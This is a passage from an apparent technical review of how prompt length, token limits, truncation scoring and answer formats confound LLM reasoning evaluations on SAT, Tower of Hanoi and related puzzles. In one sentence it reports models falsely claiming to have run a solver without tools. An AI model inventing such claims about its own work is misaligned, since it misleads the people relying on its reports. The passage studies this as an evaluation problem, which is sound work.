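| MMLU | 62.8 | −11.3 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −5.5 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.3 | −7.9 |

Masked tokens still take up positions in the prompt, so adding them changes only the distance between the information and the question. Du and colleagues link the losses to the positions that models were trained on. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when the researchers moved the blank space to the front, which put the information right next to the question.

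Larger models were much less sensitive. With blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points on GSM8K, at most about 3 on MMLU and HumanEval, and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 to 9 points on GSM8K. The paper's results for Claude are hard to use because two of the four tasks have identical numbers and the model version differs between the table and the text.

A 75-variable formula takes 2,700 to 3,600 tokens, a little less than the shortest masked filler, with which the two small models lost 2 to 11 points. Length could therefore explain part of a small model's decline on such formulas, but it could hardly explain a fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero, especially in a model as large as GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because none of the four tasks is a SAT problem, and because the filler is irrelevant by design, while a solver may need any clause of a formula.

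### Longer prompts, shorter reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are affected in another way. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long passage of Shakespeare's plays in front of each problem and counted the tokens the models then spent on reasoning. These are the results on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems:

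| Model | Accuracy alone | With Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | With Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |

All five models date from 2025 or 2026. Each reasoned 14% to 51% less, and the models that cut their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this pattern was less regular, but gpt-oss-120b again stood out. It used 66% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

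On easier mathematics problems, just a few hundred tokens of filler shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer filler shortened it by half. The models still interpreted the task correctly. In the traces that the researchers read, the model labeled the filler as irrelevant and moved on.

Most of the missing reasoning was the model checking its answer. With filler, Qwen3-32B, an earlier model, wrote 12.4% less reasoning before its first candidate answer and 36.1% less after it. Rodionov and colleagues then took reasoning written under the longer prompts, cut off the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue under different amounts of filler. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler, 26% with 128 tokens of filler, and 46% with 16,000. Since the reasoning up to that point was identical, the prompt must have caused the difference.

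For SAT, checking means going through the clauses again with the proposed assignment. If a long formula also makes a model stop checking early, the model will produce more false SAT answers, which an evaluator may attribute to weak search or a bias toward answering SAT. This is a conjecture, because Rodionov and colleagues padded prompts with irrelevant text rather than using longer formulas. A longer formula also gives a model more to write about, and in Hazra's 2025 experiments DeepSeek R1 wrote more as the input grew. The accuracy losses in *Reasoning Shift* were mostly on medium and hard problems, so the harm from length may depend on difficulty.

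### The phase transition as a natural control

Random 3-SAT can separate length from difficulty without filler. With the number of variables fixed, every added clause lengthens the prompt, but search is hardest near the transition and gets easier beyond it. As clauses are added, accuracy should decline steadily if length causes the errors, but dip near the transition and then recover if search difficulty does. The accuracy of a model that always answers SAT should also decline without recovering.

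A misreading often leaves the answer correct, contrary to what the first of these predictions assumes. A formula far above the transition usually stays UNSAT when a reader misses one clause, and one far below it is SAT either way. Occasional omissions therefore affect verdicts most near the transition, and can by themselves produce a small dip in accuracy there. A missed clause is more likely to spoil an assignment, since an assignment found without looking at a random clause violates that clause one time in eight.

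Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, ran this comparison on about 6,000 formulas with up to ten variables and densities from 1 to 11. They gave the models either the clauses or the puzzle about ordering dishes. In the decision task, the model had to answer yes or no. In the search task, it had to return a satisfying assignment or state that there was none. The main model was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the others were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, PaLM 2, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8×7B.

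Prompts grew from about 500 tokens at low density to about 1,200 at high density. GPT-4's accuracy on the search task fell to about 10% near the transition, then rose again even as prompts kept getting longer, so length alone can't explain the curve. The other five models' accuracy fell and did not recover, which either prompt length or SAT bias could explain. These models were also worse than GPT-4 at recognising UNSAT formulas, which makes SAT bias the more likely explanation.

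In a further experiment, the researchers tested reading directly by asking the models to translate the dish puzzles into formulas, which they passed to a conventional solver. With GPT-4 as translator, accuracy was close to 100% at every density, so GPT-4 could read even the longest puzzles correctly. Du and colleagues showed that a model's answers can get worse even when its recitation is perfect, but their prompts were several times longer.

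The later study by Hazra and colleagues (2025) used about 5,000 formulas and newer models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. All showed the dip and recovery described earlier. On the search task, accuracy near the transition again fell to about 10% for every model except R1. R1 was more accurate near the transition than the other models were on the easy formulas.

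### A recovery without any search

This looks like good evidence that the models' errors come from the difficulty of search. But a very simple program can produce the same curve. It tries one random assignment, returns it if it satisfies the formula, and otherwise answers that there is no solution. Its expected accuracy is

(7/8)^m + (share of UNSAT formulas)

With ten variables and 10 clauses, the first term is 26% and almost every formula is SAT. With 30 clauses, the first term is 2% and still very few formulas are UNSAT, so the program gets only a few percent right. With 80 clauses, the first-moment bound guarantees that at least 97% of the formulas are UNSAT, so the program's accuracy is at least 97%. Its accuracy falls and then recovers even though it does no search and doesn't use the length of the prompt. A model that gives up after a few attempts would have a similar accuracy curve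 but start higher.

Separating the two kinds of formula shows the difference:

| Cause of the errors | All formulas, as density rises | SAT formulas | UNSAT formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Steady decline | Decline | Decline |
| Difficulty of search | Dip, then recovery | Dip, then recovery | Recovery above the transition |
| Always answering SAT | Decline, no recovery | Always right | Always wrong |
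| One guess, then UNSAT | Dip, then recovery | Decline towards zero | Always right |

An evaluator therefore needs to measure accuracy separately for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each density, and to check the assignments the model gives. Without that check, a model that always answers SAT gets a perfect score on the satisfiable formulas. Even with the check, an UNSAT answer on a dense formula is weak evidence that the model solved it, because the model gives nothing to verify. The most informative dense formulas are the rare satisfiable ones, because a model that gives up and answers UNSAT is always wrong on them.

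Hazra and colleagues' 2025 paper splits the verdicts by label but pools all densities. Every model except R1 had trouble recognising UNSAT formulas. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that they answered UNSAT whenever a formula was dense, because a model could label the densest formulas UNSAT because of their size, miss most UNSAT formulas near the transition, and end up with the same poor average.

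Their results on satisfiable formulas are more informative. For each formula, they calculated the share of all possible assignments that satisfy it. For most models, accuracy rose with this share, both near the transition and away from it, as one would expect from a model that guesses assignments. R1's accuracy stayed about the same whether solutions were common or rare, much like a conventional solver's. The share shrinks as clauses are added, so among satisfiable formulas it also varies with prompt length.

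R1 still made reading errors. In one failure it considered only 47 of 48 clauses, and elsewhere it treated a variable as assigned after undoing that assignment. So even in a model that visibly searches, some errors come from losing track of the text.

The effect of worked examples in the 2024 study is also hard to interpret. Adding three to the prompt raised accuracy at densities leading up to the transition and lowered it on dense formulas. The examples made the prompt longer, but they may also have made the models more likely to propose an assignment, which would lower accuracy where nearly every formula is UNSAT.

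The later study's 2-SAT results raise the same problem. The transition for 2-SAT is at a density of 1, and the models other than R1 did badly around that density and better above it. Accuracy therefore improved as the prompts grew, which again counts against length as the explanation. However, the tested densities started at 1, so there are no results from the easier side of the transition for comparison. Most formulas above the transition are also UNSAT, so a model that gives up easily and answers UNSAT would improve there too.

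### Crossing the size of the formula with the length of the prompt

The cleanest design varies length and difficulty separately. Suppose an evaluator generates formulas with 20, 50 and 75 variables, each at the 50% point for its size. On Crawford and Auton's curve, these formulas have about 93, 217 and 323 clauses, or roughly 790, 1,850 and 2,750 tokens. The evaluator then pads every formula to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens, which gives nine test sets.

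If only prompt length mattered, all three sizes would score the same at any given length, and if only the formula mattered, padding would change nothing. The most likely result is that both matter and padding hurts more on the larger formulas, as *Reasoning Shift* would suggest. In that case, no single number describes the effect of length. Using the same formulas at all three lengths makes the comparison more precise, because each formula serves as its own control. The labels still have to be balanced in every set, and the models need enough room to write their answers.

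The choice of filler also matters. Blank space distracts least, but tokenizers often merge many spaces into one token, so the evaluator has to count tokens rather than characters. Prose may distract more. Filler clauses, which researchers have tried on 2-SAT, come closest to real growth in a formula. A clause such as y₁ ∨ y₂ ∨ y₃, whose variables occur nowhere else, can't change the answer, but the model has to read it to rule it out. Adding such clauses also changes the number of variables and clauses, which can alter any clue the model gets from the density. Placing filler at the front, in the middle and at the end in different runs would show whether distance matters.

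One objection is that padding measures only the effect of extra length, while some length is needed to state the problem. A random formula with 75 variables and 323 clauses takes about 3,900 bits to specify in any notation. A more compact format than DIMACS would save tokens, for example by dropping the zero that ends each clause, but the model would still have to use the same clauses.

Du and colleagues' remedy for long prompts was to have the model copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from that copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. It would not help with a random formula, because the whole formula is relevant.

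Whether reading errors should count against a model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who plans to give a model 320 scheduling constraints needs it to keep track of all of them, so the score should include reading errors. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the model can search, those errors should be excluded, but padding the prompt can't fully isolate them. Padding shows how much another 3,000 irrelevant tokens lower the score, but it can't separate the effect of reading the formula's own 2,700 tokens from the difficulty of solving it.

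## Long answers, token budgets and unsolvable instances

A long answer can lower a model's score for reasons that have little to do with search. Tower of Hanoi is the standard example. The player has to move a stack of n discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A simple method solves the puzzle. The player moves the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and then moves the smaller discs on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2^n − 1 moves.

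### How small errors add up

A single wrong move spoils the answer, so errors compound in the same way as overlooked clauses. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, a solution of L moves is perfect with probability p^L:

| Discs | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
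| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 4% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the model solves most 8-disc puzzles and almost no 12-disc ones, although no single move is harder. Plotted against the number of discs, this looks like a sudden collapse. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* reports such collapses on nine kinds of puzzle, for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Its hypothesis is that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But the paper also uses the formula p^L, which predicts an abrupt drop even for a model whose method never changes.

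*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for task length. A model with per-step accuracy p completes a task of H steps with probability s when H = ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance of success, H is 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%. A gain of 0.09 percentage points, which a short test would hardly detect, makes the manageable task ten times longer.

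The assumption that errors are independent and equally likely ignores that a model may notice and correct a mistake, or that one mistake may make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested the second possibility by inserting wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This was also true of larger models, but not of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on.

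Some moves may also be much harder than others. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for two puzzles and had them produce one move at a time. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, where red and blue checkers swap sides along a row, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 almost never got most moves wrong, but they failed more than half the time on a few. One such move limits the success rate however reliable the others are. A majority vote over many attempts doesn't help, because the model keeps making the same mistake. Which moves were hard depended on the model as well as the puzzle.

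Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a model that assumes independent errors fit their data badly. They propose instead that small errors in how the network weighs earlier tokens build up as the task gets longer, and that the output goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy should then stay near 100% for short tasks before it falls. The resulting two-parameter curve fitted most of their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. One task was to write the first moves of a 10-disc Tower of Hanoi, with the algorithm given in the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, which they attribute to accumulated noise rather than failed reasoning. The good fit supports that explanation but doesn't prove the mechanism, since another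 version of the formula fitted comparably well.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about long answers began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Newspapers covered their results widely.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg | 2^n − 1 moves |
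| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, o3-mini, and a smaller model derived from R1. All date from early 2025 or before. The paper analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator played through the moves and accepted any legal solution, not just the shortest.

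The non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of all the models fell to nearly zero. The reasoning models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then began to use fewer near the point of collapse, even though they had plenty of their token budget left. This decline was clearest in o3-mini. Putting an algorithm in the prompt did not change the size at which accuracy collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalizable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity.

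Lawsen (2025) argued in a reply the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the results mostly reflected how the experiments were designed. Lawsen credits most of the writing to Claude Opus. Some of the objections have held up better than others.

At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disc Tower of Hanoi solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc one takes 82,000, so no model could write out the 13-disc solution within the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed everything above 12 discs. But accuracy starts to collapse at 7 or 8 discs, where the solution takes at most about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges in a corrected comment that this is well before the limit. Lawsen suggests instead that models choose to abbreviate, and cites a rerun in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may account for some failures,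 but an abbreviated list would contain correct moves and then stop, and the simulator found wrong moves, typically within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves for 10 discs.

**Accumulated errors.** Lawsen also calculated that at 99.99% accuracy per token, a 10,000-token answer has less than a 37% chance of being perfect. Shojaee and colleagues responded by running R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks its most likely next token. It collapsed at 8 discs, whereas with ordinary random sampling it solved 18.2% of attempts at that size and collapsed at 9. This shows that random sampling did not cause the collapse, but errors could still have accumulated, because the most likely token can also be wrong. If R1's errors were independent, an 18.2% success rate over the 255 moves needed for 8 discs would imply 99.3% accuracy per move, which predicts success rates of 43% at 7 discs and 3%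 at 9. A constant error rate would therefore be enough to produce a collapse at about the right size. It does not easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

Lawsen is right that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution. The prompt asked how everyone should cross, so a model that recognised the impossibility could not give an acceptable answer, although Lawsen gives no example of a model recognising it. The revised paper drops these sizes rather than use a boat for four, which it says would change the puzzle too much. It keeps the result that most models already fail with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings.

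An evaluator could have caught the mistake easily with a program that checks every reachable arrangement. Six pairs and a boat have at most 2^13 = 8,192 arrangements, counting illegal ones, so the check is almost instant, and running it on every generated instance takes little compute. If the evaluator wants to include unsolvable instances, the prompt has to allow "no solution" as an answer and the grader has to accept it.

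For Blocks World, Lawsen quotes a prompt that asked for the shortest sequence of moves. Finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, while finding a nearly shortest one is easy, so models may have worked on a harder problem than the one the simulator checked. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves, but the main text still gives the shortest sequence as the objective.

Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short Lua program that prints the solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. The models were nearly always right and used under 5,000 tokens, compared with about 330,000 for the full list of moves. Lawsen notes that there were few trials. The result makes it hard to argue that the models didn't know the method. It is also compatible with the finding that putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't improve results, since a model that already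 knows the method gains nothing from reading it.

That finding is weaker for Checker Jumping, where the algorithm in the prompt tries every possible move and backtracks at dead ends, so the model still had to search. The revised paper nonetheless presents the result as evidence that models can't carry out prescribed steps even in a less familiar puzzle.

The objections therefore don't refute the drop in accuracy at moderate sizes, the early failures on solvable River Crossing puzzles, or the decline in reasoning tokens. The conclusion about reasoning is much less secure, because the Hanoi results can't show whether a model lacks a method or knows the method but makes mistakes applying it.

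### Later reruns

Asking for the solution in stages shortens each answer without changing the puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few Hanoi moves at a time, with the current position in each new prompt. The model still failed consistently from about 8 discs. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer reached the 30,000-token budget, which also suggests that the cap was not the main obstacle. Errors can still accumulate in both setups, because every stage has to be right.

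Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also reran River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzles need almost no search. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeatedly, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Everyone always travels with their own partner, so the safety rule never matters. Gemini's success therefore shows that it could follow a simple pattern for a long time. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has a far shorter solution but requires much more careful planning, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty here.

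*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system requested each move separately, discarded suspicious responses, and repeated each request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. This works when errors are rare and scattered. In Checkers Jumping, errors concentrate on a few hard moves, and o4-mini could solve 13 checkers per side (195 moves) only after Pushkin and Abbé let it look several moves ahead.

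These systems handle much of the task outside the model, including the strategy, the division into steps and the record of the current position. Their success is evidence of how reliably models carry out single steps, but little evidence of whether a model could plan the solution alone.

### Separating the plan from its execution

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps many five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it can fail only in execution.

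Without written reasoning, most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested almost always got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Reasoning models were tested for the largest number of words they could add in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's to about 99.8%. All these models date from 2025.

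So a model can fail a long task that requires no planning. This doesn't prove that execution caused the failures in the Apple experiments, but it shows that a falling curve alone is not enough to blame planning. The running total is also easier than Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, as the researchers acknowledge, while each Hanoi position depends on the previous one.

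The final answer to a satisfiability problem is short, at most one value per variable, but a model that writes out its search has to record its assumptions and dead ends. Hard formulas therefore tend to need longer reasoning, and UNSAT formulas often need the most, because the model has to rule out every assignment. A token cap affects these formulas first.

### What to do with unfinished answers

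Any test with a token cap or a time limit can produce answers that never finish. An evaluator can count them as wrong, drop them, or report them separately. In this invented example, a model gives 100 answers at each of three formula sizes:

| Size | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | Score if cut-offs are wrong | Score if cut-offs are dropped | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 92% | 90–92% |
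| Medium | 64 | 16 | 20 | 64% | 80% | 64–84% |
| Large | 27 | 3 | 70 | 27% | 90% | 27–97% |

The same answers show a steep decline in score if cut-offs count as wrong, but a dip followed by a recovery if cut-offs are dropped. The last column gives the range of scores the model could have had without a token limit, from none of the cut-off answers being right to all of them. For the large formulas, this range is so wide that the test provides almost no information about the model's ability.

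Dropping unfinished answers usually inflates a model's measured accuracy, because the questions it finishes tend to be easier. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, on GSM8K's school word problems with a limit of 512 tokens, 99.0% of finished answers were right but only 31.8% of truncated ones were. A truncated answer can be marked right because a grader can sometimes recover an answer from unfinished text. In a SAT test, dropping unfinished answers can also change the proportion of SAT to UNSAT formulas, since more UNSAT formulas may be dropped.

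Counting unfinished answers as wrong is reasonable when measuring what a model can do within a fixed budget. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) counts answers that used up 32,768 tokens as wrong, but lists them separately from requests that returned nothing. It also warns against comparing accuracy on the answers received with accuracy on the whole set. Time-outs need more caution than token limits, because a busy server can make the same model score lower. Zhang and colleagues also had to decide whether to count time-outs as wrong in their paired SAT test.

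A larger budget is the better remedy for measuring what the model can do. In a series of tests in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens reduced the share of answers cut off from 59.2% to 3.0%, and accuracy rose from 51.55% to 92.04%. But a larger budget doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced truncation from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of problems classed as hard changed no more than it did between two runs with the same limit.

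Uneven truncation is especially harmful in a comparison. In a pilot experiment in *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), 50–53% of answers were cut off when the prompt contained extra context and 38.6% when it didn't. In one condition, the reported accuracy was 63.6%, but accuracy among complete answers was 82.9%. The researchers discarded the pilot. They also found that 63.3% of one model's 2,000 judgements had hit the token limit even though a program had extracted a verdict from them, so extracting a verdict doesn't guarantee that the model had finished.

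Answers that a program can't parse raise the same problem. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that parsing failed for 12.4% of the smallest model's answers to a set of multiple-choice questions and 5.4% of the largest model's, mostly because of truncation. Counting these as wrong exaggerated the smaller model's weakness. Shojaee and colleagues instead kept only answers in the requested format. This filter may have removed a few of R1's 25 answers, because its 18.2% is not possible with 25 answers but matches 4 out of 22.

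*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) suggests multiplying the share of truncated answers by the difference in success rate between truncated and finished ones, for each model and type of problem. In the invented example, this gives 0.70 × 90 = 63 points for the large formulas, which is exactly the gap between the two scores. If the product is small everywhere, the choice of scoring rule hardly matters. If it is large, the evaluator should raise the token limit or publish the counts of correct, wrong, truncated and unreadable answers so that readers can calculate either score.

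### Writing a solver instead of searching by hand

Letting a model write code removes most of the trouble with long answers, but it changes what the test measures. A model has to apply the rule 32,767 times without error to list the moves for a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, but it only has to state the rule once to write Lawsen's Lua program. That program is also a standard programming exercise that models have probably seen many times.

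Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools for this reason. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. They also doubt that a model that can't carry out steps reliably could write complex code. Lawsen's small experiment is evidence against this, at least for simple code, because a short program doesn't require a long run of error-free steps.

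The difference is even greater for satisfiability. A model that can run code may pass the formula to a solver such as MiniSat, and the score then measures whether the model copied the formula correctly and chose a suitable program. If it has to write the solver itself, the test measures programming and knowledge of algorithms. Someone who wants a schedule or a circuit checked should probably test the model with code. But a high score with code is no evidence that the model can search on its own, and a model that scores poorly without code may still succeed at the practical task.

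Evaluators who want to exclude code can still ask for shorter answers. In the shortest Hanoi solution, the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number determines which disc moves, a rule that Raju and Netrapalli put in their prompts. Move 700 is 1010111100 in binary, so the third-smallest disc moves. A model asked which disc moves at that point can answer in one word, without writing out the previous 699 moves. This tests whether the model knows or can derive the rule, but not whether it could follow the rule to the end.

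## Yes-or-no verdicts, checkable answers and changes of wording

A one-word answer is quick to grade but can be easy to guess. For example, a model might be asked which disc moves next in the shortest solution to a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The smallest disc makes every odd-numbered move, so a model that always names it is right about half the time, compared with one time in ten for a model that picks a disc at random.

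### What a guess earns

Suppose an evaluator has a set of random 3-SAT formulas with 20 variables and 91 clauses, half of them satisfiable. The chance of guessing right depends heavily on what the question asks for:

| Question | Form of the answer | Best blind guess | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can all the clauses hold at once? | Verdict | Either answer | 50% |
| Which of these four assignments satisfies the formula? | Option | Any option | 25% |
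| At most how many clauses can hold at once? | Number | 91 | 50% |
| What is a satisfying assignment? (SAT formulas only) | Witness | Any assignment | About 1 in 95,000 |

The numerical question is as easy to guess as the verdict, despite having 92 conceivable answers, because the answer is 91 for every satisfiable formula. An evaluator can find the chance level for any numerical question by calculating the share of questions in the set that have the most common answer.

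Multiple choice has a different weakness because it replaces search with checking. A random wrong assignment violates about 11 of the 91 clauses, so a model that could never find a solution may still rule out the wrong options after reading a few clauses. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a program that turns CNF formulas into several kinds of question, avoids multiple choice for this reason.

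A witness is hard to guess because a satisfiable formula of this size has, on average, only about 11 solutions among its 1,048,576 assignments. Asking for one also exposes models that invent results. On their hardest problems, Zhao, Li and colleagues saw models claim to have run a solver when they had no tools. A model that does this still has an even chance of giving the right verdict, but almost no chance of giving a valid assignment.

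### Evidence for an UNSAT answer

An UNSAT answer has no such witness. Nobody has found a kind of proof that stays short for every UNSAT formula, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists.

An evaluator can still ask for more than the word "UNSAT", such as a contradictory subset, which is a group of clauses that can't all hold together. The whole formula would always qualify, so the subset also has to be minimal, meaning that removing any one of its clauses makes the rest satisfiable. If a formula contains the clauses x₁, ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ and ¬x₂ among fifty others, those three are a minimal contradictory subset. If a formula consists of eight clauses that each rule out a different one of the eight assignments of three variables, its only contradictory subset is the whole formula.

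To grade such an answer, a program runs a solver on the subset, then again with each clause removed in turn, which takes almost no time at the sizes that fit in a prompt. But the solver does the refuting, so the model may have located the contradiction without deriving it. A written proof is stronger evidence, because the model has to derive new clauses until it reaches a contradiction, and a checker can verify each step without searching. Proofs can be very long, though, which brings back token limits and accumulating errors.

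*SATQuest* includes tasks to find minimal contradictory subsets and minimal sets of clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable. Answers to the second task can be easy to guess, as in the eight-clause formula, where any single clause is correct.

Its test set has 140 pairs of formulas, one SAT and one UNSAT, with 3 to 16 variables and four times as many clauses. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, generally did best at giving verdicts and finding assignments, worse at satisfying as many clauses as possible, and worst at both questions about subsets. Zhao, Li and colleagues see this as a ranking of reasoning difficulty, but the answers also differ in length. Every answer is a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for a verdict, one per variable for an assignment and one per clause for a subset. A subset answer for the largest formulas needs 64 correct digits. Some of the drop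 in performance may come from models losing count, and the researchers warn that long strings may be hard for smaller models. A list of the clause numbers in the subset would be easier to write correctly.

### Two-literal clauses and the implication graph

In 2-SAT, UNSAT answers do have short evidence. A clause ℓ₁ ∨ ℓ₂ amounts to two rules: if ℓ₁ is false, ℓ₂ must be true, and if ℓ₂ is false, ℓ₁ must be true. Drawing each rule as an arrow from one literal to another gives the *implication graph*. Take this formula:

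(¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃)

The first clause gives x₁ → x₂ and the second gives x₂ → ¬x₁, so x₁ can't be true. The third gives ¬x₁ → x₃ and the fourth gives x₃ → x₁, so x₁ can't be false either. Together these implications form the cycle x₁ → x₂ → ¬x₁ → x₃ → x₁, which proves that the formula is UNSAT. A 2-SAT formula is UNSAT exactly when some variable and its negation lie on a common cycle, and a program can find such a cycle in time proportional to the formula's length.

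Es-sebbani and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICML conference in July 2026, chose 2-SAT because a model that fails on it can't blame the hardness of the search. They built formulas of known structure:

| Family | Label | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| ImplicationCycle | UNSAT | Arrows lead from a literal to its negation and back, as above |
| EquivalenceCore | SAT | Some variables are free, and each of the others must equal a free variable or its opposite |
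| Backbone | SAT | Pairs of clauses force some variables to fixed values; the other clauses are all positive or all negated |
| MonoBridge | SAT | One group of clauses has only positive literals, another has only negated ones, and a single "bridge" clause links them |

A fifth generator copies an existing formula under new names. For each setting, the researchers generated ten formulas and wrote each one in six ways, for 60 prompts per setting. The six templates describe true and false statements, people who do or don't have a letter, red and blue teams, party guests, lit and dark rooms, and open and closed doors. Each prompt told the model to think step by step, give an assignment if one existed, and end with yes or no.

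The six versions share one formula, so they tend to be easy or hard together, and sixty answers carry less information than answers to sixty separate formulas would. To account for this, the researchers averaged the versions of each formula before testing for significance.

### Right verdicts with wrong assignments

Their main results cover seven open models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives percent accuracy for three of them, with every setting except the number of clauses at its middle value. "V" is the accuracy of the verdict, and "W" is the share of satisfiable formulas for which the model gave a valid assignment.

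| Family | Clauses | Llama 3.3 70B: V | W | Qwen3-Next-80B: V | W | GPT-OSS-120B: V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquivalenceCore | 10 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| EquivalenceCore | 50 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 8.3 | 100.0 | 8.3 |
| Backbone | 100 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 98.3 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| MonoBridge | 10 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MonoBridge | 200 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 16.7 | 73.3 | 23.3 |
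| ImplicationCycle | 100 | 20.0 | – | 76.7 | – | 40.0 | – |

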